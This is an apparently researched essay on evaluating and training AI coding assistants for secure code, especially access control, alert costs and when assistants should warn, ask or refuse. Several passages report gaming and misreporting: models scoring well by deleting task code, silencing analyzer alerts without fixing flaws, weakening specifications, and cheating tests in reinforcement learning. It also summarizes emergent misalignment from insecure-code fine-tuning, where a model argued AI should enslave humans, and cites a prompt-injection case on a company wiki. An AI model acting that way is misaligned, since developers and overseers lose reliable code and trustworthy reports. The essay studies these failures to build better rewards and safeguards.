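A model can improve its security score by doing less of the task. *Rethinking the Evaluation of Secure Code Generation* (Dai, Xu and Tao, 2026) re-evaluated four well-known methods from 2023 and 2024. Two train the model, one controls how the model picks each word, and one rewrites the prompt. Earlier studies had mostly tested security on one set of tasks and functionality on another. When Dai and colleagues tested both on the same code, many of the methods cut the original model's performance by more than half.

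The methods often deleted the vulnerable lines or produced code unrelated to the task. In one case, a model had to create files with a random digit in each. With the security method on, it wrote only the imports and the shell of a function. Tessa and colleagues cite a result in which counting only working programs lowered the score of SVEN, one of the four methods, from 72% to 29%.

A model can also make an alert go away without making the program secure. Lunghi and colleagues found this in roughly 9% to 12% of the cases on RiskyPy where Steering had intervened. They treat the figure as an upper limit, because some of those programs were insecure for unrelated reasons.

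Training on an analyzer's feedback doesn't penalize the model for flaws the analyzer misses. Dai and colleagues found that CodeQL can miss more than 20% of the vulnerabilities in generated code, including one in a function that ran whatever command the user supplied. When Le and colleagues tested CodeQL on programs with known flaws, it found only 34% of the flaws. It also flagged 18% of the secure cases. In an example from Tessa and colleagues, CodeQL failed to track an attacker's data inside an error-handling block and so missed a flaw that Bandit reported.

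It's less clear whether training pushes models toward such blind spots. Tessa and colleagues predict that models trained against analyzers will learn to match patterns instead of reasoning about security. The falling scores in FALCON's smaller model fit this prediction but don't prove it. The score counts only programs that both work and are secure, so it could also have fallen because fewer programs worked.

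| Failure | Measured | Still a prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Less working code | Empty programs under REAL's findings-only reward; deleted code under older methods | Code that passes weak tests but omits the rest of the task |
| Alert gone, program still insecure | Up to 12% of cases on RiskyPy under Steering | Models trained on an analyzer's reward learn to hide flaws from it |
| Blind spots | CodeQL misses many flaws in generated code | Training makes those flaws more common |

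Other feedback can be worse than an analyzer's. Le and colleagues had GPT-5.4-mini revise its code over five rounds with different kinds of feedback, then scored the results with tests that it never saw:

| Feedback | Gain by its own verdict | Gain on hidden tests |
|---|---|---|
| FALCON's attacks | 33.3 points | 25.2 points |
| CodeQL | 5.0 points | 6.7 points |
| A language model that reads the code | 16.0 points | 0 points |
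| Security tests written by a language model | 11.8 points | −1.7 points |

The gain with CodeQL was small but real. The language model that read the code reported a large improvement when there was none. A company that replaces an analyzer with a language model to cover more kinds of flaws may therefore get a reward that is easier to obtain without fixing any of them.

### Three invoice endpoints

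For access control, a more basic problem than gaming is that the reward can be the same for code that checks ownership and code that doesn't. Suppose a model in training writes three versions of the invoice endpoint: one with no owner filter, one with the correct filter, and one that answers every request with "not found". An ordinary analyzer finds nothing wrong with any of them. A functionality test rules out only the version that denies everyone, so the other two get the same reward.

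Two requests are enough to separate them. In one, Ada asks for her own invoice and should get it. In the other, a two-account test, she asks for Ben's and should get "not found". Let $L = 1$ if the legitimate request succeeds and $D = 1$ if the application denies the other one, with 0 otherwise. The access reward is

$$r_{\text{access}} = L \times D$$

| Endpoint | Analyzer findings | Ada gets her own invoice | Ada is denied Ben's | Tests minus findings | Access reward |
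|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No owner filter | 0 | yes | no | 1 | 0 |
| Correct filter | 0 | yes | yes | 1 | 1 |
| Denies everyone | 0 | no | yes | 0 | 0 |

Suppose the model writes four answers, three with no filter and one with the correct filter. Under the usual reward, all four score 1. None is above average, so the training step doesn't change how likely the model is to write the filter. Under the access reward, the average is 0.25. The answer with the filter is 0.75 above it and the others are 0.25 below, so the model becomes more likely to write the filter.

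Multiplying the two results gives no reward to an endpoint that denies everyone. An average would give it half the reward, and a model that rarely wrote a correct filter might learn to write such endpoints. The drawback of multiplying is that the model learns nothing from a group of attempts if none is correct. In the *Last Secure Code Benchmark*, about 20% of agents' attempts at invoice-type tasks were both working and secure. If every attempt had that chance, a group of eight would contain at least one success 83% of the time ($1 - 0.8^8$). Smaller models and harder tasks would produce more groups with no successes.

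Nobody appears to have published a model trained on such a signal, although most of the parts exist. Von Arx and colleagues built a system that generates backend tasks and exploits, but for testing models rather than training them. *SecPI* (2026) describes 6,776 training tasks for web backends, made by combining 484 descriptions with 14 programming frameworks, but the tests for these tasks cover only functionality. FALCON runs real attacks during training, but its detectors come from general descriptions of software weaknesses, and a record that Ada received invoice 1042 doesn't show whether she was entitled to it.

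Someone also has to specify the intended policy for each task, that is, who may read what, and the model has to be able to work it out from the description or the surrounding code. If every training task restricted each invoice to the customer it belonged to, the model could earn full reward by always adding an owner filter. It would then break the billing team's shared tool. Training on pairs of tasks with nearly the same code but different policies would discourage the model from always adding the filter.

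The tests also need to be hard to cheat. If Ben's invoice is always number 1042, the model could learn to block that number, so the accounts and invoices should change from run to run. Some tests should put Ben's account number in the request, to catch an endpoint that accepts it without verification. Changes that send data to more recipients would need a separate test of logs and outgoing data.

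The model shouldn't write the access policy or the tests. *Verifier-Grounded Agentic RL for Provably Correct Code* (2026) deals with training models to write programs and proofs that the programs meet a specification. In this kind of training, a model can earn reward by weakening the specification until it is trivially true. Likewise, a model that could edit the access policy could write "any customer may read any invoice" and pass every test.

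### When flawed examples change more than the code

Training on insecure code can affect more than the code a model writes. In *Emergent Misalignment*, Betley, Tan and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which a user asks for ordinary code and the assistant supplies code with a security flaw, without mentioning the flaw. In one example, the code copies a file and then lets every user on the machine read and change the copy.

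The fine-tuned model then misbehaved in conversations unrelated to code, for example by giving harmful advice and arguing that AI should enslave humans. It did so in about 20% of its answers to a selected set of questions, while the original model never did. In a control experiment, the training examples showed users asking for insecure code for a computer security class. Training on these examples didn't have the same effect, so the flawed code alone can't explain the change, and it mattered that the user hadn't asked for it.

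An assistant that silently removes an owner filter is doing something similar, and an ordinary analyzer wouldn't filter that example out of the training data. The risk from normal training data is probably much lower than in the experiment, where every example was insecure. Nobody seems to have tested examples whose only flaw is a missing access check, which can look like an honest oversight. Still, when a training example has to widen access, it's safer if the assistant's answer says so.

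A badly designed reward might also teach misconduct. *It's Just a Small Weapon* (November 2026) used reinforcement learning to train OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-20b on coding tasks with tests that a model can cheat. Some copies had first gone through character training, which aims to give a model stable rules or values. The study then measured cheating on new tasks, including some that a model can pass only by cheating because the tests contradict the instructions. Character training didn't prevent the cheating. The study didn't involve access control, but it suggests that if a reward encourages a model to silence an analyzer, a company can't rely on the model's good character to compensate.

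## What false alarms cost

Most edits to a program don't change who can read its data. Unauthorized widening of access is rare, so a coding assistant that checks every edit for it will raise mostly false alarms, even if the check is fairly accurate.

Suppose developers make 1,000 changes with an assistant's help, and 20 of them widen access without authorization. The 2% is an assumption, because nobody seems to have measured the real rate. If a detector flags a share $r$ of the 20 unauthorized changes and a share $f$ of the other 980, its precision is

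$$\text{precision} = \frac{20r}{20r + 980f}$$

Yang and colleagues measured both shares for two coding agents and for FLINT, their tool that verifies the authorization checks a model lists. FLINT also sorts its definite findings into tiers. The strictest tier contains findings where the model was asked to defend the code but described an attack on it instead.

| Detector | Unauthorized changes flagged, of 20 | Other changes flagged, of 980 | Precision |
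|---|---|---|---|
| FLINT, all definite findings | 17 | 267 | 6% |
| FLINT, strictest tier | 10 | 44 | 18% |
| Claude Code harness | 18 | 121 | 13% |
| Codex CLI harness | 19 | 224 | 8% |

The false-alarm rates behind this table were measured on endpoints that developers had just repaired, not on ordinary edits. A tool that checked only what each edit changed would probably have a lower rate on ordinary edits, because an edit such as changing a button's color should almost never set off an alert. The rate could be higher for a tool that checked the whole endpoint after every edit, since FLINT reported definite findings for about half of the endpoints in five complete applications.

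Yang and colleagues read 24 of the top-tier findings from those applications. Eight were real or plausible flaws, seven had little impact, and nine weren't flaws. Eight of 24 is a third, which is better than the 18% in the table, but a whole application contains years of accumulated mistakes, so flaws may be more common there than in new edits.

Precision depends as much on the assumed 2% rate of unauthorized changes as on the quality of the detector. Suppose only 200 of the 1,000 changes touch code that handles stored data, and all 20 unauthorized changes are among them. Running the Claude Code harness on only those 200 would give 18 correct alarms and 22 false ones, for a precision of 45%. But selecting the 200 could miss some unauthorized changes, because an edit to a shared helper such as `to_dict` can send email addresses to a log without looking like a change to access.

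### When a warning is worth giving

A detector that is usually wrong can still be useful, because a leak may cost far more than a few minutes spent on a needless warning. Let $p$ be the probability that a particular change is unauthorized, $L$ the loss if it goes live, $h$ the chance that the developer heeds a correct warning, and $c$ the cost of a needless one. Warning avoids an expected loss of $phL$ and wastes an expected $(1-p)c$. It is worthwhile when $phL > (1-p)c$, which rearranges to

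$$p > \frac{c}{c + hL}$$

The figures in the next table are illustrative. Ten dollars is ten minutes of a developer's time at $60 an hour. Blocking a legitimate change costs more, because work stops until somebody overrides the block, but a developer can't miss it.

| Response | $c$ | $L$ | $h$ | Act when $p$ exceeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warning that developers always heed | $10 | $2,000 | 1 | 0.5% |
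| Warning that developers heed a quarter of the time | $10 | $2,000 | 0.25 | 2% |
| Blocking the change | $500 | $2,000 | 1 | 20% |

On these numbers, even FLINT's full list, at 6%, is worth showing to developers, but none of the detectors is good enough to block changes. The conclusion about blocking depends heavily on the size of the typical loss. If that were $50,000 instead of $2,000, the threshold for blocking would fall to 1%.

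In practice, $h$ also probably falls as warnings pile up, which the formula doesn't account for. Suppose developers heed 70% of correct warnings when they see only FLINT's strictest tier. The ten correct warnings then prevent $14,000 in losses and the 44 false ones waste $440, a net gain of about $13,600. If developers tire of the full list and heed only 25% of its correct warnings, the 17 correct warnings prevent $8,500 and the 267 false ones waste $2,670, a net gain of about $5,800. The full list produces a larger net gain only if developers heed nearly half of its correct warnings.

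### How developers respond to warnings

Developers can ignore correct warnings too. In 2006 Google began running FindBugs, an analyzer for Java, over its whole codebase every night and listing the results on a dashboard, which few engineers visited. In 2009 hundreds of engineers spent a week on the warnings. They reviewed 3,954, filed bug reports for 44% and fixed 640, or 16%, according to *Lessons from Building Static Analysis Tools at Google* (Sadowski, Aftandilian and colleagues, 2018). Many of the warnings therefore seemed valid but not important enough to fix.

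Sadowski and colleagues list false alarms as one of several reasons why developers ignore analyzers. The tool may not be part of the developer's normal work, or it may report a problem that never occurs in practice. The fix may take too much effort, or the developer may not understand the warning. Google therefore counts a report as an "effective false positive" whenever the developer takes no positive action, even if the report is right.

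At Google, up to 10% of the findings from a code review check can be effective false positives. Checks that stop a program from compiling must have none. Reviewers can click "Not useful" on a finding, and the team switches off an analyzer that gets too many of these clicks. Sadowski chose the 10% limit "somewhat arbitrarily", but it matches the cutoff at other companies. Access detectors are far from meeting that limit. If 20 of every 1,000 changes were unauthorized, the Claude Code harness would have to cut its false-alarm rate from 12.3% to about 0.2% for 90% of its alarms to be right.

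Wording accounts for some of the clicks. One Google check was correct every time, yet about once a week a developer reported it as wrong. The reports stopped when the team rewrote the message to state the rule directly. Access warnings probably need to be just as direct. For example, "any logged-in customer can now read any invoice" states the problem, which a developer would have to work out from "Missing authorization in `show_invoice`".

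Timing can matter even more than the rate of false alarms. Facebook first ran Infer, an analyzer that looks mainly for crashes and similar bugs, once a night and assigned the results to engineers. According to the 2019 article *Scaling Static Analyses at Facebook*, they fixed almost none of them. When Facebook instead posted results from the same analysis as comments during code review, engineers fixed over 70%, though the rate of false alarms was the same. The engineers explained that during review they were already thinking about the code, and the alerts usually concerned something they had just done. A coding assistant can warn even earlier, while the developer is describing the task.

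*Go Home Copilot, You're Drunk* (Cynthia, Widyasari and colleagues, 2026) examines 54,713 review comments by three AI tools in 341 open-source Python projects. Developers marked 72.9% of GitHub Copilot's comments as resolved, 67.2% of Cursor's and 54.8% of Codex's. These are optimistic estimates of $h$, because a developer can mark a comment as resolved without changing any code. The paper also cites an earlier study in which 60% to 70% of AI comments remained unresolved.

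Most of the unresolved comments got no reply. Cynthia and colleagues read 470 discussions where someone had replied. In 114 of them, the developer had accepted the comment but left it open. The most common objection, in 112 cases, was that the code was intentional, and in another 67 the comment was incorrect. Developers will often object to an access warning because the change was intentional, for instance when they meant to let accountants see their clients' invoices.

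Comments that included a code change were the most likely to be resolved, while long and complicated ones were resolved less often. *Does AI Code Review Lead to Code Changes?* (2025) also found that developers acted more often on short comments that contained a lot of code. They acted less often on comments about experienced contributors' changes. That could be a problem for access warnings, since experienced developers may be the ones who edit shared permission code.

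Du, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing False Positives in Static Bug Detection with LLMs*, provide a direct estimate of the cost $c$. They interviewed five developers and reviewers at the Chinese technology company Tencent, who said inspecting one alarm takes about ten minutes. A second person checks any alarm the first dismisses, so a false alarm can take 20 minutes. In the researchers' sample of 433 alarms, 76% were false. An access alarm could take longer than 20 minutes if the developer has to ask somebody else who should see the data.

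### Approving without reading

Coding agents already ask developers many questions, mostly for permission to run commands or edit files. *Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of 107 practitioners about these prompts. Only 47.7% said they read them carefully, while 33.6% said they skimmed them and 20.6% said they approved by default. A third said they had become less careful over time. The true share is probably higher, because people don't like to admit this.

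Salerno and colleagues also cite a report that users of Claude Code approve 93% of its prompts. That figure alone doesn't prove fatigue, because most of the requests may deserve approval. They cite another study that is more worrying, in which 113 people supervised a simulated day of an agent's work. A person had explicitly approved most of the actions that went beyond what the agent should have done.

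Real accidents show a similar pattern. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyzes 290 reports of agents damaging files and finds that the way users reviewed the agent's actions contributed to the damage in 105. In 80 of these, the user had turned on automatic approval. In 31 of them, the approval prompt didn't give enough information to judge the action. For example, a request to run `python3 setup.py` looks routine, but the script could do anything.

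These prompts concern what an agent does on the developer's machine, and developers might pay more attention to a warning about who can read customers' invoices. In Salerno and colleagues' survey, 76.6% said they look harder at requests to write, delete or gain higher privileges, and 63.6% at requests they didn't expect. But developers will see access warnings in the same window as routine prompts, and after 40 trivial questions in a session, they will have less attention left for the next one.

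### Calibration

The warning threshold applies to one change at a time, so an assistant needs an estimate of $p$ for each change. The model could provide this estimate, but it is useful only if the model is well calibrated. For example, about 10% of the changes that the model rates as 10% likely to be unauthorized should turn out to be unauthorized.

The usual measure is expected calibration error. It sorts $N$ answers into bins $B_1, \dots, B_k$ by confidence, then averages the gap between confidence and accuracy:

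$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{i=1}^{k} \frac{|B_i|}{N}\,\big|\,\text{accuracy}(B_i) - \text{confidence}(B_i)\,\big|$$

A model that always claims 90% confidence and is right 60% of the time has an error of 0.3.

*An Empirical Study of Security Calibration in Large Language Models for Code* (Siddiq, Rahman and Santos, 2026) measured how accurately three models estimate the security of code they generate. Each model wrote 12,000 programs for 100 Python tasks and then estimated the probability that each program was secure. The researchers checked the programs with functionality tests and attacks. The calibration error was 0.46 for GPT-4o-mini, 0.41 for Qwen3-Coder-Next and 0.25 for Gemini-2.0-Flash, nearly all of it from overconfidence.

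The researchers also counted cases of "False Trust", in which a model rated a program at least 80% likely to be secure but the program failed the tests. These cases made up 17.5% to 38.3% of each model's programs, and 70% to 83% of its answers when the task was to fix a vulnerability in a real project.

Those figures exaggerate the security problem because any program that didn't work counted as insecure, regardless of the attack results. Between 45% and 82% of the rise in calibration error on real projects came from code that didn't build. When the researchers removed the Python programs that failed functionality tests, the models' errors on the rest fell to between 0.15 and 0.29. All three models are also well behind current models, which may judge their own code better.

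Even so, a 2% threshold works only if the assistant can distinguish a 1% risk from a 3% risk, and a model whose confidence is off by 15 percentage points or more can't do that.

Good calibration wouldn't be enough either. An assistant that gave each of the 1,000 changes a 2% chance of being unauthorized would be perfectly calibrated but useless, because it wouldn't identify the 20 unauthorized ones. Siddiq and colleagues recommend using a model's confidence only to decide which code people should review first. A team can then use its own records to estimate how likely a warning is to be right. If six of the last 100 warnings of a certain kind were right, the next one has roughly a 6% chance of being right, regardless of the model's confidence.

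### Sending fewer alerts

A language model can reduce the number of alerts by screening them first. Du and colleagues tested a system that combines a model with static analysis. With Claude Opus 4, it removed 94% of the false alarms and kept 88% of the real bugs. With GPT-4o, it removed 98% of the false alarms but kept only 75% of the real bugs. The system costs at most 12 cents an alarm, far less than ten minutes of a developer's time.

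The Claude rates probably wouldn't hold for FLINT's alerts. The Tencent alarms were about empty pointers, array bounds and division by zero, which a careful reader can check in the code, but the code may not show whether an accountant is supposed to see an invoice. If the rates did hold for all 284 alerts, 15 correct and 16 false ones would remain, and precision would rise from 6% to 48%. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) also warns that coding agents that filter security alerts can suppress real vulnerabilities.

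An assistant can also limit its reports to access that its own edit added. Infer does something similar by giving each problem a fingerprint that ignores line numbers, so an old problem doesn't look new when the code around it moves. Any before-and-after comparison hides older flaws, and this one might also miss a copied flaw if it has the same fingerprint as the original.

Reporting only new access also requires a detector that gives the same result each time it runs on the same input. A solver that compares two written policies does this, but FLINT's results vary between runs. An assistant that ran a tool like FLINT before and after an edit would wrongly attribute some of the model's variation to the edit. Running the tool several times on each version would help, but it would take more compute.

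Ranking is meant to put the most serious alerts at the top. Facebook's *Fix Fast* (2021) describes engineers with hundreds of tasks in their backlogs, where important alerts could get lost among unimportant ones. For access changes, a simple score that multiplies the sensitivity of the data by the number of new recipients can produce the wrong order. Suppose email addresses have a sensitivity of 2 and payslips 5. A log line that shows email addresses to 12 engineers scores 24, while a rule that lets one dismissed bookkeeper read payslips scores 5, though most companies would worry more about the bookkeeper.

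A cutoff on the score adds another risk, because several small changes can pass where one large change would not. *Approve What, Exactly?* (2026) simulates this for agents that make payments. An attack that split one payment into small pieces always succeeded when the rules required approval only above a certain amount, but never when they limited the total. An assistant that ranks access changes could keep a running record of who has gained access to each kind of data.

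Grouping combines alerts that have the same cause. If an assistant adds the email field to `to_dict`, and 12 places in the billing application log the result or send it elsewhere, a tool that follows the data may raise 12 alerts. One alert that names the edit and lists the 12 destinations takes much less time to read. But if 11 of the destinations are internal logs and the twelfth is an outside analytics company, a developer who approves the group approves them all. Splitting the group by type of recipient would give the outside company a separate alert.

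Recording approved exceptions stops an assistant from asking the same question again. If a developer confirms that accountants may read their clients' invoices, later edits to that feature shouldn't trigger the same alert. Google's experience suggests sharing these records across the project. When individual engineers could customize FindBugs, members of the same team saw different results, and use of the tool declined.

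Exceptions can grow too broad. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) notes that "always allow" options reduce fatigue but silently widen what the user trusts. Salerno and colleagues advise against treating repeated approvals as a lasting preference, since the user may only be tired. An exception for accountants should therefore specify the role, the data, the reason and who approved it. A broader exception, such as "ignore alerts in `invoices.py`", would also suppress the alert if somebody later deleted the owner filter.

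Exceptions also go out of date as the code changes. *Memoir* (Guan, Hou and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that stores the reasons past alerts were false and checks that a reason still applies before using it to dismiss a new alert. The study started with 865 CodeQL alerts on Java projects, nearly 96% of them false. The system recognized every false alarm among the alerts held back for testing, and 97.66% of the alerts it dismissed were false.

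The remaining 2.34% matters a great deal because real vulnerabilities were so rare. Of the roughly 130 alerts in the test set, only five or six would have been real, and the published rates imply that the system dismissed about three of them. The same could happen with access alerts, so a team that relies on stored exceptions should regularly have somebody reread a sample of the silenced alerts.

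## Whether an assistant should warn, ask or refuse

After a correct alert about access, the assistant still has to choose what to do. The options range from carrying on without a word to declining the work. Here they are in order of how much they get in the developer's way, for an edit that would delete the owner filter from the invoice endpoint:

1. **Comply silently.** The assistant deletes the filter and describes the change as a bug fix.
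2. **State the widening.** It deletes the filter and adds that any logged-in customer can now read any invoice.
3. **Ask who approved it.** Before editing, it asks who decided that customers may read each other's invoices.
4. **Offer a narrower change.** It proposes extending the filter to cover only the customers who should have had access.
5. **Wait for confirmation.** It prepares the edit but doesn't apply it until the developer agrees.
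6. **Refuse.** It declines to write the edit.

Warning or asking assumes that somebody is there to respond. *Threat Landscape of Vibe Coding and the Road to Secure Autonomy* (Jha, Anand and colleagues, 2026) sorts coding systems into six levels by what a person still has to approve. At the lowest level, the person approves every suggestion. At the second-highest, an agent plans, writes, tests and submits changes by itself, and the person sees only the finished outcome. If such an agent has a question about access when nobody is available, it can leave the existing filter in place, finish the rest of the task and put the question at the top of the pull request.

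### Three requests

No single response suits every request. Here are three that a developer might send about the billing application:

- **A clear feature request:** "Let an invoice's owner share it with their accountant. The accountant can view it but not edit it." The attached specification has the finance director's approval.
- **A vague bug report:** "Some users get 'not found' on invoices. Make the error go away."
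- **A hidden export:** "Give our marketing partner an address that returns every customer's invoices. Title the change 'update dependencies' so the reviewers don't look."

| Response | Sharing feature | Vague bug report | Hidden export |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comply silently | works, but reviewers have to find the new access themselves | may expose every invoice | exposes the invoices and hides it |
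| State the widening | enough | helps only if somebody reads it | the developer already knows |
| Ask who approved it | the specification already answers this | useful | the developer could lie |
| Offer a narrower change | nothing narrower would do the job | often the best fix | doesn't deal with the false title |
| Wait for confirmation | needless delay | sensible before deleting the filter | a "yes" settles nothing |
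| Refuse | blocks an approved feature | blocks an ordinary bug fix | appropriate |

The assistant should still write a sentence about what data the sharing feature makes visible and to whom, even though the finance director approved the feature. If the assistant writes that accountants can now see an invoice's total, due date and internal notes, a reviewer may realize that nobody meant to share the notes.

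With the vague bug report, the assistant should find the cause first. Perhaps some old invoices have a stray space in the account number, so the filter hides them from their owners. Removing the spaces would let the owners see those invoices without giving anyone else access. But if the failed requests come from people outside the owner's account, the code may not show whether they are accountants or former employees. The assistant should then ask "Who are these users, and should they see these invoices?" rather than "Who approved this?", because a developer can answer the first question even if they never thought about access.

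The hidden export could itself be legitimate, since the company may have a contract with the partner and its customers' consent, but it doesn't need a false title. The assistant can decline to write that title and offer to build the export under an accurate description. If the developer insists on hiding the export from the reviewers, the assistant should decline to build it as well.

### Leaving enforcement to permissions and review

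Wei and Xiong (2026) argue in *Access Control for Agentic AI* that authorization, not model alignment, should control AI agents, so that protecting data doesn't depend on a model's judgment. Outsiders can give a model text that it may treat as an instruction. Wei and Xiong cite results suggesting that agents may always be vulnerable to some attacks of this kind, and conclude that the defense has to be outside the model.

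In the billing project, an outsider could claim in a bug report that support staff are cleared to read payslips, and the assistant might believe it. A row-level security rule in the database would still deny them access. The rule is applied the same way every time, including to code that people write.

Wei and Xiong are mainly concerned with what an agent may do, but limits on the agent don't determine what the code it writes will allow. They point out that permission to send mail doesn't specify which mail. Similarly, permission to edit `invoices.py` covers both adding the owner filter and deleting it. To catch a deleted filter, a company needs checks on the code itself, such as two-account tests, code review and rules about what can go live.

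The main objection is that many users have no such checks, so a remark from the assistant may be the only notice they get of a problem. Jha and colleagues note that people with little or no programming experience now build and publish whole applications by chatting with an AI. They cite an audit that found at least one vulnerability in more than 90% of 200 vibe-coded applications. *Security Vulnerability Patterns in AI-Generated Code* (2026) reports flaws in every script it examined and argues that a non-expert reading the code wouldn't see them. Professionals skip checks too. *Security of LLM-generated Code* (2026) calls it paradoxical to expect developers who use AI to save time to spend that time verifying that the code is secure.

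A company that hosts vibe-coded applications could add its own checks, such as refusing to publish a database table without row-level security. This check would catch a table open to everyone, but not a rule that lets in the wrong people.

Using both kinds of protection is the obvious answer, and it works if one doesn't weaken the other. Let $a$ be the share of unauthorized changes that the assistant stops with a useful warning, and $b$ the share of the rest that review catches. The share that gets through is

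$$(1-a)(1-b)$$

If review alone catches half of the changes that widen data access, an assistant that stops 40% of them before review reduces the share that gets through from 50% to 30%. But reviewers may relax once they expect the assistant to speak up. If they then catch only 20% of the changes that reach them, 48% get through, and nearly all of the benefit is lost. These numbers are illustrative, and nobody seems to have measured how much reviewers relax.

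### Disclosing every widening

A second view is that the assistant should always tell the user when a change widens data access, and leave the decision to them. The assistant can often detect that a change lets more people read invoices, for example, and the developer usually knows whether those people should have access, or knows whom to ask. Disclosure takes one sentence and doesn't block the change, and in a pull request it also reaches the reviewers.

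For this to work, the assistant has to notice the problem and mention it without being asked. In *Do LLMs Consider Security?*, Sajadi, Le and colleagues (2025) tested whether models do this. They collected 300 questions from the programming forum Stack Overflow in which the code had a security flaw but the person asking hadn't mentioned security. Another user had pointed out the flaw in half of the questions. For the other half, where nobody had, the researchers disguised the code, for example by renaming variables, to make the models less likely to recognize it from their training data. They gave each question to three models and read all 900 answers.

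| Share of answers that warned about the flaw | GPT-4 Turbo | Llama 3 | Claude 3 Opus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flaw pointed out on the forum | 40% | 28% | 22% |
| Flaw not pointed out, code disguised | 17% | 13% | 12% |

In one question, a developer asked why some web addresses ended in stray characters. The code also switched off the check that a website is genuine. All three models explained the stray characters, but none mentioned the disabled check.

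Logging sensitive information, which widens access to it, was among the flaws the models flagged most often. They warned about it in 32 of 87 answers to the familiar questions (37%, compared with 30% for all flaws), but in only one of 18 answers to the disguised questions. The study probably provides little evidence about missing owner filters, because Sajadi and colleagues selected the flawed code with CodeQL, which rarely detects that flaw.

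The models date from 2024, and nobody appears to have repeated the test with current ones. The closest newer evidence is Sun and colleagues' 2026 finding that agents rarely mention flaws in their own code but identify most of them when asked to review it. So the problem may be more that models don't look for flaws unless asked than that they can't find them.

Sajadi and colleagues tried two remedies on 50 questions where all three models had failed to warn. They first added the words "Address security vulnerabilities" to each question. GPT-4 then warned about 19 of the 25 familiar flaws, but only six of the 25 disguised ones. When they added CodeQL's description of each flaw instead, GPT-4 addressed 24 of the familiar flaws and 20 of the disguised ones. An assistant that runs a before-and-after comparison and receives the result should therefore disclose far more than one that relies on noticing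 flaws itself. With CodeQL's descriptions, however, four of GPT-4's 50 answers dealt only with the security problem and ignored the developer's question.

The main objection to relying on disclosure is that developers may not read it. Before the main study, the researchers examined 102 technical ChatGPT conversations that mentioned security and that developers had shared publicly. ChatGPT raised the subject first in 69 of them, and the developer followed up in only 14 of those. Some of the other developers may have acted on the advice without replying. Most of ChatGPT's remarks were also easy to skip, because they were general reminders with no details about the code.

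This is a reason to write better disclosures and fewer of them. The earlier estimate of when a warning is worth giving also depends on how often people heed it. "Former employees of a customer can now read its invoices" gives the developer something to decide, unlike "Remember to consider security". That specific disclosure belongs in the pull request's description, where someone other than the developer who asked for the change will see it, because the developer may not have the authority to widen access.

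### Refusing to help hide an exposure

Telling the user about the exposure doesn't help if the user wants it. The customers whose invoices would go to the marketing partner aren't in the conversation and can't object. Reviewers could object for them, but the false title is meant to keep reviewers from looking. A third view is therefore that the assistant should also refuse changes that the user wants to conceal or that are plainly unlawful. Refusing to conceal a change also protects the other safeguards, because reviewers have to examine a change to find a problem in it.

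The objection to refusing is that the model might overrule people who know the policy better. Suppose a company suspects fraud in its billing team and gives an outside auditor access to the team's records. The company has a good reason not to tell the team, which may include the usual reviewers. An assistant that refused because the change hides access from reviewers would obstruct a proper investigation. Secrecy can be legitimate in ordinary development too. Open-source maintainers often give a security fix a bland title so that attackers don't learn about the flaw before users have updated.

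These cases call for a narrow rule, because keeping a change from the public, or from the people under investigation, is different from deceiving everyone responsible for approving it. In the fraud case, the assistant could offer to send the change to a reviewer outside the billing team. If it still refuses wrongly, an investigator has to write a few lines of code by hand or find a colleague to do it, whereas complying wrongly may let every customer's invoices leave the company without anyone else knowing.

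Refusal is also less effective than it seems. A determined developer can ask for the export without mentioning any plan to hide it, then change the title afterwards. The assistant would have no reason to refuse, and only review or a check on outgoing data might catch the hidden export.

### What data protection law requires

An assistant meant to refuse "plainly unlawful" exposure of personal data often won't have the facts on which the law depends. In the European Union, Article 25(2) of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) requires organizations, by default, to process only the personal data necessary for each specific purpose. The rule covers how much data they collect, what they do with it, how long they keep it, and who can access it. In particular, the default settings must not make personal data accessible to "an indefinite number of natural persons" unless the individual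 takes some action.

A public storage bucket full of customers' invoices would be a clear problem, since anyone on the internet could read them and no customer chose that. Deleting the owner filter exposes each invoice only to the other customers, a limited group, but the general rule still applies because those customers don't need the invoice for any purpose. The sharing feature is easier to justify, since access starts closed and opens only when the owner adds an accountant. (An invoice can contain personal data about people other than its owner, so the owner's choice doesn't settle everything.)

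It is harder to tell whether support staff need to see invoices. That depends on their job and on why the company collected the data, so the same line of code could be lawful in one company and unlawful in another.

Article 25(2) of the GDPR places the duty on the controller, the organization that decides why and how to process the data. The billing company is the controller of its own customer records, even if a contractor or a coding assistant wrote the code. Recital 78, an introductory passage of the GDPR, encourages software producers to take data protection into account, but Article 25(2) puts no duty on them. An assistant that silently widens access can therefore put its user in breach of the law without itself breaching that article.

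Liu and colleagues cite a €251 million fine that the Irish Data Protection Commission imposed on Meta in December 2024 over a design defect that exposed the profiles of 29 million Facebook users. The commission attributed €110 million of it to Article 25(2). The defect came from a video upload feature, added in 2017, that in some circumstances gave one user full access to another's profile. Fines like this give a company good reason to want an assistant that mentions new access even when it's adding a feature. But an assistant can rarely conclude that a request is plainly unlawful, so illegality will justify refusal in few cases.

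### What OpenAI and Anthropic tell their models

OpenAI and Anthropic both publish instructions for how their models should behave, and both sets come close to the third view. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) is more specific about access. It lists "Expanding permissions to systems or data" as a side effect, alongside deleting files and spending money. Under it, a model should minimize side effects, tell the user about them, and prefer actions that are easy to reverse. The model should also stay within a scope of work that it and the user both understand, and ask before going beyond it.

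The rule seems to apply more to an agent's own actions, such as changing a live permission, than to what its code will do later. Still, when a developer has an agent edit a cloud policy or an access check, new access is most naturally read as a side effect that the agent should tell the developer about.

OpenAI tells the model to respond to vague requests by making a safe guess, stating its assumptions and asking questions where appropriate. One of its examples is a request that contains only code and failing tests, with no instructions. When the model acts as an agent and the user's goals are unclear, it should lean toward caution and avoid harm that can't be undone. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec*, from March 2026, describes the same approach for agents that have to fill in details themselves. OpenAI also warns against asking users to confirm trivial actions, because they may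 get used to approving everything.

The *Model Spec* describes a similar case. A user tells the assistant to follow the security instructions on a company wiki, but an attacker has added steps that turn off two-factor authentication and give outside accounts administrative access. The correct response is to point out that these steps are suspicious and ask the user to confirm them.

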